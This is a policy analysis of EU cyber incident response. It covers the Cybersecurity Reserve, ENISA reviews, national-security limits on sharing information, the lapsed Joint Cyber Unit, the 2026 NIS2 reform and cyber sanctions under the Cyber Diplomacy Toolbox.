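ENISA has to answer Latvia by 10:00 on Wednesday. The act's 48-hour deadline applies only to this decision, so experts may not be at the plant by then. The authority and the provider still need an agreement that covers liability, among other things. ENISA's templates for these agreements should save time. Even so, homes could be without heating for three days or more before the extra experts start work, and the Latvian teams would have to manage until then.

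A member state can request help from the Reserve for a *significant* incident. No government has to declare a large-scale incident first, which avoids one of the main obstacles to escalation. The attack doesn't have to cross a border, but it must affect an organisation in one of the sectors that NIS2 lists. Organisations outside those sectors can't receive the Reserve's help, even after a severe attack.

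If Latvia asks for help, it must also tell the CSIRTs Network that it has done so. This duty is firmer than the one in NIS2, which requires states to inform others only "where appropriate". A government that wants to keep an attack quiet therefore has a reason not to ask.

If the Council has activated the IPCR for a large-scale incident, the support follows the IPCR's procedures as well. The act doesn't specify how those procedures would fit with the 48-hour limit, which could cause confusion in a crisis where several states ask for help at once.

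### Who sends the experts, and who pays?

The experts come from private security companies, which the act calls trusted managed security service providers. To be selected, a company must show that its staff are competent and independent, and that it has done similar work for national authorities or critical organisations. It must be able to work in the languages a member state requires, and its staff need security clearance if that state requires it. Together, the providers must be able to cover every member state, but each company need not serve all of them.

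Companies based in the EU but controlled from outside it can take part only if there is a real risk that European-controlled companies can't supply enough of the necessary skills, and if the security risk of using the foreign-controlled companies is proportionate. The rule makes sense because responders may see a hospital's or power company's most sensitive systems, but it could also exclude some of the most experienced firms.

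The Digital Europe Programme pays for the Reserve. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) gives its budget as €36 million. The European Parliament's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) gives a larger figure, €44.451 million, but this is an estimate for the whole part of the cybersecurity budget that the Commission manages directly, from which the Reserve is funded.

According to press accounts of the audit, the €36 million covers 2025 to 2027 and is divided evenly between member states, which gives each about €1.3 million, or roughly €440,000 a year. At an assumed price of €1,500 per expert per day, each state could pay a team of 15 for about 12 working weeks over the three years. That could help one company a lot with a difficult recovery, but it would be little help in a campaign against dozens of hospitals.

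An even split guarantees something to every country, and €1.3 million is worth more to Malta than to Germany. But it gives up much of the benefit of a shared fund. Serious attacks rarely hit every state at once, so a common pool could, like insurance, give a great deal to the few states that need it in a given year. With equal shares, a state could run out of help during its worst attack while other shares remain unused. Equal shares also make the act's priority rules less important, because states compete less for the same services. How serious these drawbacks are depends on how easily ENISA can move unused money between states during a crisis.

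### Help that becomes training

Providers can convert emergency service days that a state doesn't use into preparedness services, such as exercises and training. They must set out the terms for this when they bid for the contract.

States may use this option a lot, judging by ENISA's earlier support programme, on which the Reserve builds. According to press accounts of the audit, 84% of the programme's spending in 2023 went on preparedness. Nine member states, a third of the total, asked for on-call response services for 2024 to 2026.

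Low demand for emergency help could mean that most governments already have enough staff or contracts of their own. They may also have preferred tests and training because they could plan them in advance, or been reluctant to admit that they needed help. The spending figure doesn't show which of these explanations apply, and it comes from a programme with different rules. Spending on preparedness is also sensible if it prevents attacks. But a state that has spent its whole share on training has none left if a serious attack follows, so governments would be wise to keep some days unused until late in each contract.

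### Has anyone used the Reserve?

All member states have access to the Reserve, but outsiders can't see as easily who has used it. Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* says that Moldova was the only non-EU country to have benefited by the time the Commission proposed support for Ukraine. The report doesn't describe any particular deployment there, so "benefited" could mean only that Moldova had gained access.

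The Council has since approved Ukraine's inclusion too, so Ukraine can now ask the Cybersecurity Reserve for help with significant or large-scale incidents, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine*. Digital Watch dates Moldova's inclusion under the Cyber Solidarity Act to 2024, which can't be right because the act entered into force on 4 February 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025).

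Countries outside the EU face more steps than member states. They need an agreement with the EU that covers the Reserve, and must tell the Commission what response capabilities they have. The Commission checks at least once a year that they are preparing properly and that helping them fits the EU's foreign policy. The Council then authorises support for up to a year at a time. It may limit how long the help for a single request lasts, but the limit can't be shorter than 75 days. The Commission assesses each request and must reply "without undue delay", but it has no 48-hour limit. The yearly renewal could be a weakness for Ukraine, which faces constant attacks during a war, because its access would end if the Council failed to agree in time.

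ENISA told Agence Europe that it would be ready to deploy the Reserve in Ukraine as soon as the country became eligible, but that it couldn't give details of services or users. This is reasonable, because naming a victim would tell attackers that it had struggled to cope, and other governments might then hesitate to ask for help. But ENISA could publish the number of requests, the average response time and the share of days used for training without identifying anyone. Without figures like these, the public can't tell whether the Reserve is useful or mostly idle.

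Officials do receive such information. After each deployment, the authority that received help sends a summary to the Commission, ENISA and both networks. ENISA also reports to the NIS Cooperation Group at least twice a year on how states have used the Reserve. Better public evidence may come from the Commission's evaluation of the whole act, which it must complete by 5 February 2027 and report to the European Parliament and the Council. It must cover how many hubs exist, how much information they share, and how well the emergency mechanism works.

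In 2026, participants in ENISA's Cyber Europe exercise practised activating the Reserve for the first time, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*.

### Security tests and help from neighbours

The emergency mechanism also gives states grants to test critical organisations before an attack. The Commission chooses the sectors from those that NIS2 treats as highly critical, after consulting ENISA, EU-CyCLONe and the Cooperation Group. Organisations in those sectors can volunteer for tests, such as having specialists try to break into their systems. If a test reveals a problem, the national authority should, where appropriate, check whether the organisation has fixed it. States can get separate grants for training, exercises and monitoring in other sectors.

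Voluntary tests probably attract organisations that already take security seriously. A water company that has neglected its systems for years would benefit more from a test but may be too embarrassed to volunteer, so the grants will do most good if national authorities approach such companies directly.

A member state can also send technicians to another and have the EU pay towards the cost. NIS2 already requires national teams to help each other within their capacities, but a small team may hesitate to lend three of its ten specialists for a fortnight. The ECCC can award the grant without a competition and, in justified cases, cover costs incurred before the application. In the heating example, Estonian technicians could leave for Latvia on Monday and Estonia could apply for the money later, at the risk of being turned down. This may be faster than using the Reserve, and a neighbour's team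 may already know the people and systems involved.

### Reviewing an incident afterwards

The Commission or EU-CyCLONe can ask ENISA to review a significant or large-scale incident. ENISA carries out the review with support from the CSIRTs Network, but it needs the approval of the member states concerned. It should consult governments, industry, users of security services and, where appropriate, the organisations that suffered the attack. Everyone it consults must disclose possible conflicts of interest. This matters because a security company might have sold the product that failed.

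The report covers the main causes, the exploitable vulnerabilities and the lessons learnt, and can recommend improvements. ENISA sends it to both networks, the states concerned and the Commission. The report must leave out details of any unpatched flaw that attackers are exploiting, since these would help other attackers. An affected state can ask for the information to be anonymised.

ENISA can publish a version of the report but doesn't have to. A public version may include only reliable information that is already public or that the states concerned agree to release. The act doesn't require ENISA to announce that it has started or finished a review, so it may have completed one even if no report has been published.

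The need for approval is the mechanism's main weakness. A review of the September 2025 airport attack could have established what each government knew and why none of them notified the others. But Belgium, Germany and Ireland would all have had a say in whether it went ahead, and a critical report could have embarrassed each of them. If one had refused, ENISA might still have been able to study the attack on the technology provider in the other countries, but its review would have been incomplete.

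Approval also has a practical purpose, because ENISA depends on national authorities for logs, interviews and access to the victims. It would probably learn little from a country whose government opposed the review. A reasonable compromise would let a government withhold sensitive details but not stop the review. This would require changing Article 21 of the act, which also sets no deadline for a report. Governments and companies could therefore wait a year or more for lessons they need within weeks, while the same attackers move on to other countries.

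## Why do member states keep information and operational control to themselves?

ENISA can't review an attack without the approval of the states concerned, and it can't make them share what they know. Governments have kept this control partly because the EU treaties leave national security to them, and partly because they have practical reasons to say little about an attack. In 2021 the Commission tried to bring national and EU responders together on one platform, but the Council reacted so cautiously that the platform never came into operation. Since January 2026 governments have been having a similar argument over how much ENISA should do.

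### What may a government withhold?

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU must respect the essential functions of its member states, and national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each of them. The treaty doesn't define national security. The EU Court of Justice lets governments decide what their security interests are, but it has ruled that a government can't set EU law aside merely by invoking them.

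Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm the essential interests of its security. The words "it considers" leave the first judgment to the government. The Court of Justice can review that judgment, and it expects the government to show that relying on the exception was necessary.

NIS2 repeats these limits in Article 2 and adds some of its own:

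| Paragraph | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2(6) | Leaves the states' responsibility for national security and other essential functions untouched |
| 2(7) | Excludes public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement |
| 2(8) | Lets a state exempt other organisations from security and reporting duties for their work in those areas, or for services they provide only to the excluded bodies |
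| 2(11) | Releases states and organisations from supplying information if disclosure would be contrary to essential interests of national security, public security or defence |
| 2(13) | Limits the exchange of confidential information, such as business secrets, to what authorities need in order to apply the directive |

Paragraphs 7 and 8 exempt certain organisations or activities, so a military intelligence agency never has to report to a CSIRT under NIS2. Paragraph 11 matters more for escalation because it applies to information about any organisation. A hospital can send its national CSIRT a complete report, and the government can still keep parts of it from other countries. The paragraph also mentions public security, which is a broader reason to withhold information than the treaty article gives.

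### An attack that stops at the border

Suppose a pipeline company in Romania also carries gas to Hungary and Bulgaria. On Monday at 09:00 it confirms that someone has broken into the system that controls its compressors. That afternoon it sends an early warning to the national CSIRT, adding that gas supplies to both neighbours could be disrupted.

Romania's intelligence service recognises the internet address the intruder is using because an informant inside the group passed it on. If the CSIRT sent the address to every other team in the network, a team that investigated it carelessly could alert the intruder, and the group might then identify the informant.

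Under Article 23(6) of NIS2, Romania should inform Hungary, Bulgaria and ENISA where appropriate, but Article 2(11) means it doesn't have to pass on the address. Because the gas is still flowing, the government may also decide to keep the break-in secret while the service watches the intruder. Hungary and Bulgaria then hear nothing, and Romania has broken no rule as long as disclosure really would have harmed its essential security interests.

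Meanwhile, the same intruder is inside the network of a gas storage company in Bulgaria. Its engineers have seen one odd connection and ignored it. If they had the address, they could search their logs and find the break-in within an hour.

The exemption applies to specific pieces of information rather than to a whole incident. If Romania can safely tell its neighbours to check a particular remote access product, without mentioning the informant or the pipeline, it has no security reason to withhold that advice. But nobody outside the country can tell whether Romania shared as much as it safely could. The Commission could take a government to court for withholding too much, but it would first have to learn of the attack, and a judgment could take years.

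Romania's intelligence service could also share what it knows with other services, or with the EU Intelligence and Situation Centre (INTCEN), which produces threat assessments from what national services volunteer. The information might then reach diplomats in Brussels but not the engineers in Bulgaria.

### Practical reasons to say little

Intelligence services often depend on information from other countries' services, which may share it only on condition that it isn't passed on. A government that breaks this condition may receive less information in future, so it can have good reason to withhold even a fact that is harmless in itself.

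Police investigations also require secrecy, though usually for a limited time. Detectives may want to seize a server before its owner learns that they have found it, and national law may forbid prosecutors to disclose evidence. A warning sent after the arrests may still help other countries repair their systems, but it will be too late to prevent the first wave of damage.

Companies worry about customers, lawsuits and competitors, so they may put less in an incident report if they expect it to be shared with all 27 member states. Governments may also want to avoid embarrassment, for example when a regulator inspected the victim a month before the incident and found nothing wrong. Embarrassment isn't a legal ground for withholding information, but outsiders can't easily tell it from a genuine security concern.

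Trust is also uneven. A government may trust another country's intentions but doubt that its CSIRT can keep information secret. In its 2026 report on cybersecurity in the Union, ENISA gave member states an average of 71.53 points out of 100 on its overall index but only 54.76 for their CSIRTs, whose maturity varied between countries, according to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026).

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of 26 other governments had an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23%. With three recipients, it would be about 3%. The real chances are unknown, but this difference helps explain why states accept firmer duties in the smaller cyber hubs.

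The country that shares a secret carries most of the risk, while the benefit goes mainly to others. Each government can therefore have a sensible reason to withhold information, even if they would all be safer sharing it.

### The Joint Cyber Unit

The European Commission tried to change this habit in its *Commission Recommendation of 23.6.2021 on building a Joint Cyber Unit* (2021). It wanted responders to exchange information on a "need to share" basis instead of a "need to know" one. It complained that civilian cybersecurity teams, police, diplomats and the military were handling attacks separately, with no common platform for exchanging information safely or mobilising help.

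The Commission envisaged the Unit as a physical meeting place, using the offices ENISA was opening in Brussels next to CERT-EU, and a virtual platform with secure tools. ENISA would provide the secretariat. The other main participants would be Europol, CERT-EU, the Commission, the EEAS, the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe. The European Defence Agency, the chairs of two policy groups and a representative of the member states' joint military cyber projects would support them. The Unit would not be a new agency, and its participants would sign memoranda of understanding and keep their existing powers.

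National experts would form Rapid Reaction Teams to help a state that asked. The Unit would also keep a list of the people and equipment available across the EU, write a joint situation report and maintain a crisis response plan. The Commission set out four steps:

| Step | Deadline | Work to complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 December 2021 | Assess how to organise the Unit and identify the available capabilities |
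| 2 | 30 June 2022 | Prepare response plans and start joint preparedness activities |
| 3 | 31 December 2022 | Make the Unit operational, with teams ready to deploy |
| 4 | 30 June 2023 | Bring in private companies and report on progress |

A review was due by 30 June 2025. Between the second and third steps, the Commission and the High Representative were to present a joint report and ask the Council to endorse it. The Unit would start work only after the Council had endorsed the report, so governments could stop the plan by withholding endorsement.

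Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, urged the co-legislators not to lower their ambitions and warned that national sovereignty could divide the Council, according to Mangin's *European Commission proposes new Joint Cyber Unit for more cooperation*.

The Council of the European Union replied on 19 October 2021, ten weeks before the first deadline. Its *Council Conclusions on exploring the potential of the Joint Cyber Unit initiative* (2021) acknowledged the Unit only as "an initiative to be considered". Ministers restated that national security is each state's sole responsibility and stressed that any participation would be voluntary. Each state would also continue to decide for itself whether to blame a foreign power for an attack.

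Ministers asked for more thought about the legal basis, the Rapid Reaction Teams and the response plan, all central to the proposal. Before agreeing on objectives, they wanted to find out where information wasn't reaching the people who needed it. They invited the EU and its member states to set "milestones and a timeline" instead of adopting the Commission's deadlines. They said only that the EU and its member states "could" explore, under the Council's political guidance, the working group that was supposed to prepare the Unit.

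An earlier draft included a warning that the Joint Cyber Unit could not work effectively unless every member state took part in decisions at each step, according to Agence Europe's *Joint Cyber Unit member states want to keep room for manoeuvre*. The adopted text keeps the demand for involvement but leaves out the warning.

The Unit never became operational, and it seems to have lapsed without a formal decision to end it. The Commission's plan was only a recommendation, so nobody had to repeal it. The Council's doubts were probably the main reason the Unit failed, because the plan's third step depended on the Council's endorsement. The Unit also became less obviously necessary in 2022, when NIS2 gave EU-CyCLONe a legal basis and the Commission set up its own Cyber Situation Centre.

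Several of its functions have since reappeared in other forms, though they didn't necessarily all grow out of the 2021 plan:

| Planned for the Unit | Closest later equivalent |
|---|---|
| Rapid Reaction Teams of national experts | The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, staffed by private companies, and grants for states that send technicians to each other |
| Incident and Crisis Response Plan | The 2025 Cyber Blueprint |
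| Threat information from national and cross-border monitoring centres | Cyber hubs |
| Joint situation report | EU-CyCLONe's situation reports and ENISA's joint cyber assessment report |
| Secure tools for all participants | Common tools that the Blueprint asks EU bodies and networks to agree on by the end of 2027 |
| One platform for civilian teams, police, diplomats and the military | No full equivalent, only recommended contacts and joint meetings |

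The Reserve shows most clearly what had to change after the Unit. It was set up by a regulation, which gave it the firm legal basis that the Unit had lacked. It also hires private companies, so no government had to lend its own specialists, and the EU found it easier to share money than staff or confidential information. The Council gave the regulation its final approval on 2 December 2024 (De La Feld, 2024), nearly three and a half years after the Commission proposed the Unit.

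### The January 2026 package

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a directive to amend NIS2 and a new regulation, often called the Cybersecurity Act 2, to replace the Cybersecurity Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*, ENISA would issue early threat alerts, help respond to ransomware with Europol and the CSIRTs Network, and develop services for managing vulnerabilities. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* also lists ENISA's tasks in relation to the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe, including guidelines and secure communication tools.

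The changes to NIS2 would make ENISA part of the CSIRTs Network, for which it now provides the secretariat. According to Horváth, a lawyer who analysed the text, ENISA would also study cross-border risks, could recommend that regulators from several countries examine a company together, and could take part in such work on request. An organisation hit by ransomware would have to report how the attackers got in and what steps the organisation took to limit the damage. If asked, it would also have to disclose ransom demands and payments.

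ENISA would need far more resources. Its budget would grow by over 75%, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), and each member state would second two experts to it, for a total of 54. In 2025, ENISA had the equivalent of 11.3 full-time staff working on operational cooperation. Not all of the experts would work on crises, but adding even a third of them would more than double that team.

Member states generally liked the aims but had many questions. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (22 May 2026) records requests for clarification on the early alerts, a planned ransomware helpdesk and ENISA's role in the CSIRTs Network. Several delegations questioned the cost of seconding experts. The voting rules of ENISA's Management Board also needed more discussion. Of the 27 states, 23 sent written comments on the parts about general provisions and ENISA.

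Several states also asked the Council's lawyers whether the legal basis was appropriate. The Commission relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. The Council can pass such a law by qualified majority, so a single government can't veto it. If the lawyers found that some of the tasks belonged to national security, the EU might not be able to assign them to ENISA.

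The Czech Senate set out the objections most plainly in its *Reasoned opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026). It supported stronger cyber resilience but wanted ENISA to remain mainly a supporting and coordinating body. The Senate opposed parallel communication channels and direct links between ENISA and companies covered by NIS2, and was concerned that the proposed changes could concentrate sensitive data at EU level. On ransomware, it objected to demands for information that responders don't need and that could damage a victim's reputation.

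The European Parliament's lead lawmaker on the regulation, Markéta Gregorová, is also Czech but takes a different view. She wants a larger operational role for ENISA and supports a single reporting point for incidents, according to *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (Tar, 2026).

The Council has moved away from the Commission's proposal, made in the separate Digital Omnibus, for a single reporting point run by ENISA. Under the negotiating position the Council announced in October 2026, each country would have its own entry point, with an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the position also includes clearer arrangements for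 cross-border incidents. A company's report would reach a national authority first, so ENISA would still depend on that authority to pass it on, as it did in the airport attack of September 2025.

Governments were still changing the main proposal in late November 2026. According to Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber*, they dropped a power to designate a whole country as a cyber threat, which many thought was aimed at China, and chose to judge suppliers case by case. Fear of trade retaliation seems to have influenced that decision more than secrecy did. The rest of the reform remained in place.

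The Commission was hoping for a political agreement by early 2027, according to McDermott's *New EU cybersecurity package* (2026). Member states would then have a year to transpose the NIS2 changes, so the changes would probably not apply everywhere before 2028. Even 2028 seems optimistic, since the current directive was transposed late.

### Pooling or national control?

One argument for pooling information is that attackers reuse their tools, so an indicator from Romania could protect companies in 26 other countries. But Romania gets little of that benefit and will tend to share too little if left to choose. Pooled information can also reveal attacks that no single country would notice, which is the idea behind the cyber hubs. According to InfoCom, ENISA found in 2026, nine years after the first Blueprint, that the EU still lacked a common, complete and timely picture of a crisis. Smaller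 states would gain most from pooling, because they can least afford to collect the same information themselves.

Supporters of pooling can also partly answer the secrecy argument. An engineer in Bulgaria who is told what to look for doesn't need to know who the informant was. ENISA could combine reports and remove the details that identify a victim before sending out a warning.

One argument for national control is that a national team knows an affected company's engineers, speaks their language and can visit the site. Another is that a minister who orders a pipeline to shut answers to the voters who may lose their heating, while ENISA's director doesn't. The company could also receive conflicting instructions if ENISA dealt with it directly as well.

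Compulsory sharing could also leave CSIRTs with less information, because an intelligence service that expects a CSIRT to send everything to Brussels may stop sharing information with it. A central store of reports would list the weak points of power companies and hospitals across Europe, and a single break-in could expose them all, whereas a leak from a national database would reveal only one country's weaknesses. The Commission suffered a serious cyberattack in November 2026 that paralysed internal tools and may have exposed personal data, according to Clubic.

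The Commission's supporting analysis doesn't settle the matter. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first version of the package's assessment and accepted a later one with reservations. This is a reason to doubt the estimates, but it doesn't show that a stronger ENISA would fail.

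The effect of a stronger ENISA or firmer duties to share information depends on what governments are withholding. If it is mostly the names of informants and the methods of intelligence services, a stronger ENISA will learn little more than it does now, and probably shouldn't. If it is mostly routine information about criminal attacks, national security is a poor reason to withhold it, and firmer duties could help a great deal. The airport attack looks closer to the second case, because it was ransomware against a commercial supplier and was already in the news.

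In its 2026 report, the European Court of Auditors called for a study of how national security laws slow the sharing of information. Such a study would be most useful if it recorded how often authorities relied on these laws, what kind of information they withheld and how long the delays lasted. It should also include cases in which officials withheld information without a legal reason. Otherwise, delays caused by habit or embarrassment could be attributed to the law.

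Governments could improve information sharing without waiting for the study by agreeing to send basic technical indicators, without the victim's name, to the CSIRTs Network within a fixed time. A country could withhold them only if a senior official signed a refusal on security grounds. Under this rule, Romania could still have protected its informant, but a senior official would have had to decide that the secret was worth the risk to Bulgaria.

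## How does the EU name and sanction those behind an attack?

Governments also decide for themselves whom to blame for an attack. The EU can accuse or punish an attacker only if no member state blocks the decision. It does so through the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, a set of responses ranging from quiet talks to sanctions.

### What is in the toolbox?

The EEAS and the Commission presented the idea to national ambassadors in March 2017, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Conclusions on a Framework for a Joint EU Diplomatic Response* (2017). Foreign ministers adopted it on 19 June, in the Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on a Framework for a Joint EU Diplomatic Response* (2017). Guidelines from that October sort the measures into five groups:

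| Group | What the EU can do |
|---|---|
| Preventive | Train officials in other countries, explain EU policy and build trust with other governments |
| Cooperative | Ask another government to help stop an attack, through talks or a formal diplomatic approach |
| Stabilising | Issue a public statement, adopt Council conclusions or deliver a diplomatic protest |
| Restrictive | Impose sanctions |
| Support for members' own responses | Help a victim state that responds lawfully, including one that has invoked the mutual defence clause |

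The EU's response should be proportionate to factors such as the scale, duration and impact of the attack, according to Digital Watch's *EU Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox* (2017). Some measures don't require the EU to name an attacker. For example, it can ask a government to shut down servers that criminals are using on its territory without claiming that the government is behind the attack.

The mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, is the most serious option. It obliges the other member states to help one that suffers "armed aggression on its territory". A cyberattack would probably qualify only if it caused deaths or destruction comparable to a military attack. The other governments provide this help directly, without needing the Council's approval. France used the clause after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015.

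The 2017 toolbox dealt with one incident at a time, which suited one-off attacks better than groups that attack for years. Member states revised the guidelines in June 2023 and, according to *More Thoughts, More Words, Different Actions*, added a longer-term approach. The EU can now plan a series of measures against a particular group instead of waiting for its next attack. The Council of the EU's *Revised Implementing Guidelines of the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox* (2023) also covers how states can attribute attacks together, without changing their powers. An annex is classified, so outsiders can't see all of the rules.

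The EU used several of these measures at once on 13 July 2026. The High Representative publicly blamed the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's security service, for espionage and sabotage in Europe. The Council adopted sanctions the same day, in parallel with the United Kingdom for the first time, according to the EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). France planned to summon the Russian ambassador, according to Pitsuriak's *The EU has imposed sanctions on a Russian network*.

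### Three kinds of attribution

Attribution can mean a technical finding, a legal conclusion or a political decision, and each needs different evidence.

Technical attribution links an attack to a group or person. Investigators compare the malware, servers and attackers' habits with those in earlier cases, but attackers can plant misleading clues, and good analysts can disagree. In its February 2026 paper, EuRepoC linked the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, the GRU. In July the EU blamed the FSB's 16th Centre for attacks on Polish heat and power plants, apparently including the December attack. Both accounts point to Russia, so the disagreement barely weakens an accusation against the Russian state, but it would matter a great deal for sanctions against one of the two units.

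Legal attribution means determining whether a state is responsible for an attack under international law. A state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In July 2026 the Council accused criminals, hacktivists and companies "linked to Russia, including actors operating under its instructions, direction or control", as quoted in Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia’s cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026). The word "including" leaves open which of these groups meet the legal test.

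Political attribution is a government's decision to publicly accuse someone of an attack. A government that is sure who attacked it may still stay silent to protect an informant, avoid retaliation or settle the matter privately. It may also accuse an attacker without waiting for the rest of the EU, as France did when it blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the refrigeration attacks of October 2026.

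Each member state decides for itself whether to blame a government for an attack. National services collect most of the intelligence, and an accusation affects trade and diplomatic relations that differ from country to country. The 2019 sanctions law explicitly protects this right. Putting a hacker on the EU's list doesn't amount to blaming the hacker's government, and each member state remains free to decide whether that government was responsible.

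National control makes joint accusations rare. For 2025, EuRepoC found no joint attribution of any incident that targeted the EU. The July 2026 statement seems to have partly filled that gap by covering the Polish attack, about six and a half months after it happened.

### From national intelligence to a Council decision

A decision usually starts with information from national intelligence services, which they can share directly or through INTCEN, the EU's intelligence centre. Diplomats in the Council's Horizontal Working Party on Cyber Issues then discuss it and consider whether and how to respond. The agenda of one meeting, published by the Council of the EU (2023), lists a classified INTCEN briefing before a discussion of the toolbox.

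The proposal can then go to the Political and Security Committee, made up of national ambassadors who deal with foreign and security policy. They weigh the response against the EU's wider relations with the country concerned. All 27 governments must agree to a public statement on behalf of the whole EU.

Sanctions take more steps. A member state or the High Representative must propose each name, and specialist diplomats check the legal text before it goes to Coreper and the Council. The Council decides unanimously (Infobae, *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques*, 2026). A government can abstain without blocking the decision, but a single vote against blocks it.

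The government with the evidence therefore has to persuade 26 others, some of which have little ability to check its claims, while revealing as little as possible about its sources. Ivan, a policy analyst writing before the EU had cyber sanctions, treated attribution and collective action as separate problems. Better forensics would help with attribution but wouldn't stop a government from blocking sanctions to protect its trade.

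### What does a sanctions listing require?

The Council created the cyber sanctions regime on 17 May 2019, through Decision (CFSP) 2019/797 and Regulation (EU) 2019/796. Those listed under it have their assets in the EU frozen, and nobody in the EU may make money available to them. Listed individuals also can't enter the EU.

According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the sanctions regime covers people and organisations that carry out or attempt attacks, support them with money, technology or materials, or are involved in other ways. An attack must have a "significant effect", and a failed attempt must have had the potential for one. The Council can consider how badly the attack disrupted services, how many people and countries it affected, how much money it cost and what data the attackers took. The attack must be an external threat, for example because it came from outside the EU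 or used infrastructure outside it. The EU can also impose sanctions over attacks on non-EU countries and international organisations if this would serve its foreign policy.

Each entry on the list contains a statement of reasons. In the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026), the entry for the hacktivist group Z-Pentest mentions an attack on a Danish water utility in December 2024. Another entry concerns "Impuls" LLC, which allegedly handled servers and payments for GRU hackers while having no formal link to the Russian state. The published reasons summarise the accusations but don't include the evidence.

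A person on the list can ask the EU's General Court to annul the listing. The EU Court of Justice set the standard in 2013 in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. The reasons for a listing must be specific and have a solid enough factual basis, and if the person contests them, the Council has to prove them. Later that year the court upheld the annulment of sanctions on Fulmen, an Iranian company accused of supplying equipment to a nuclear site. The Council had cited confidential sources but gave the judges nothing they could use to check the accusation.

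Secret intelligence that convinces ministers may still be useless in court. The General Court can examine classified material without showing it to the claimant, but only if the government that supplied it agrees to hand it over. The Council is therefore safer relying on published indictments, company records and technical reports, though this probably slows it down because it may have to wait for others to publish them.

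Mistaken identity is another risk. The entry for Maksim Voronin, accused of developing and selling the LummaC2 malware, gives his nickname but no date of birth, and describes him as "allegedly Russian". A bank with a customer of the same name might freeze the wrong account.

Listings lapse unless the Council renews them, which it has done once a year. The current listings run until 18 May 2027 and the legal framework until 18 May 2028. When the Council renewed the listings in May 2026, it updated the reasons for four people and one entity, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Cyber-Attacks Regime* (2026). Eight countries outside the EU, including Norway and Ukraine, promised to align their policies with the renewal, as The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026) reports.

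### The first listings and the delay

The Council used the regime for the first time on 30 July 2020, against six people and three entities:

| Listed | Accusation |
|---|---|
| Two Chinese nationals and a company in Tianjin | Involvement in Operation Cloud Hopper, which reached companies' data through their IT service providers |
| Four GRU officers | An attempt to break into the Wi-Fi network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague |
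| Chosun Expo, a North Korean company | Support for attacks including WannaCry |
| The GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies | NotPetya, which destroyed data around the world, and attacks on Ukraine's power grid |

The cases show how widely the Council can apply the regime. Dutch intelligence stopped the four officers before they got into the network, so the Council listed them for an attempted attack. It listed Chosun Expo for supporting attacks, which is easier to prove than writing the malware.

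The listings came long after the attacks, and later ones have often been slow too:

| Attack | Date of attack | Date of listing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| German parliament | Spring 2015 | 22 October 2020 | About 5½ years |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | 30 July 2020 | 3 years 2 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | 30 July 2020 | 3 years 1 month |
| OPCW attempt | April 2018 | 30 July 2020 | 2 years 3 months |
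| Attacks on Estonia | 2020 | 27 January 2025 | 4 to 5 years |
| Danish water utility | December 2024 | 13 July 2026 | 1 year 7 months |

The EU had no cyber sanctions regime before May 2019, so some of the early delay was unavoidable. But the Council then took another 14 months to list anyone. The Netherlands had publicly named the four GRU officers in October 2018, almost 22 months before the EU listed them, so the need to identify them can't explain the wait.

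In *Attribution* (2021), Annegret Bendiek and Matthias Schulze studied the cases behind the 2020 listings. They found that the process was slow and relied on intelligence from NATO partners, and that it was unclear how much weight the EU gave to each legal criterion. The Estonian case suggests that the problem outlasted the regime's early years. The Danish case was faster, but one case isn't enough to show that the process has improved.

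### How many are on the list?

In May 2025, six years after the regime began, it covered 17 individuals and four organisations, according to UNN's *EU extends sanctions for cyberattacks until 2026*. After the Council added the pro-Russian hacktivist group NoName057(16) on 16 November 2026, it covered 27 individuals and 12 organisations, according to Fakti's *New Wave of Sanctions Against Moscow*. The total rose from 21 to 39, and all the additions came in 2026. The number may soon change, because the EU was also preparing new sanctions against Iran in mid-November.

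The total leaves out hackers whom the EU has sanctioned under other regimes. In December 2025, the Council used its separate regime against Russian destabilisation to list members of a GRU unit and a hacking group that had attacked Ukraine and targeted EU states, according to EU Neighbours East's *Russian hybrid threats*. Press reports of the July 2026 package counted nine people, but the cyber list grew by only eight because the ninth, a GRU commander, was put on the Russia list.

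### Do naming and sanctions deter attackers?

EU institutions have made strong claims for the toolbox. In a follow-up to the 2017 conclusions, the Council of the EU said that signalling the likely consequences "influences the behaviour of potential aggressors in cyberspace". The EEAS described the July 2026 package as "significantly raising the costs" of Russia's behaviour. Neither statement provides evidence that attackers changed their behaviour.

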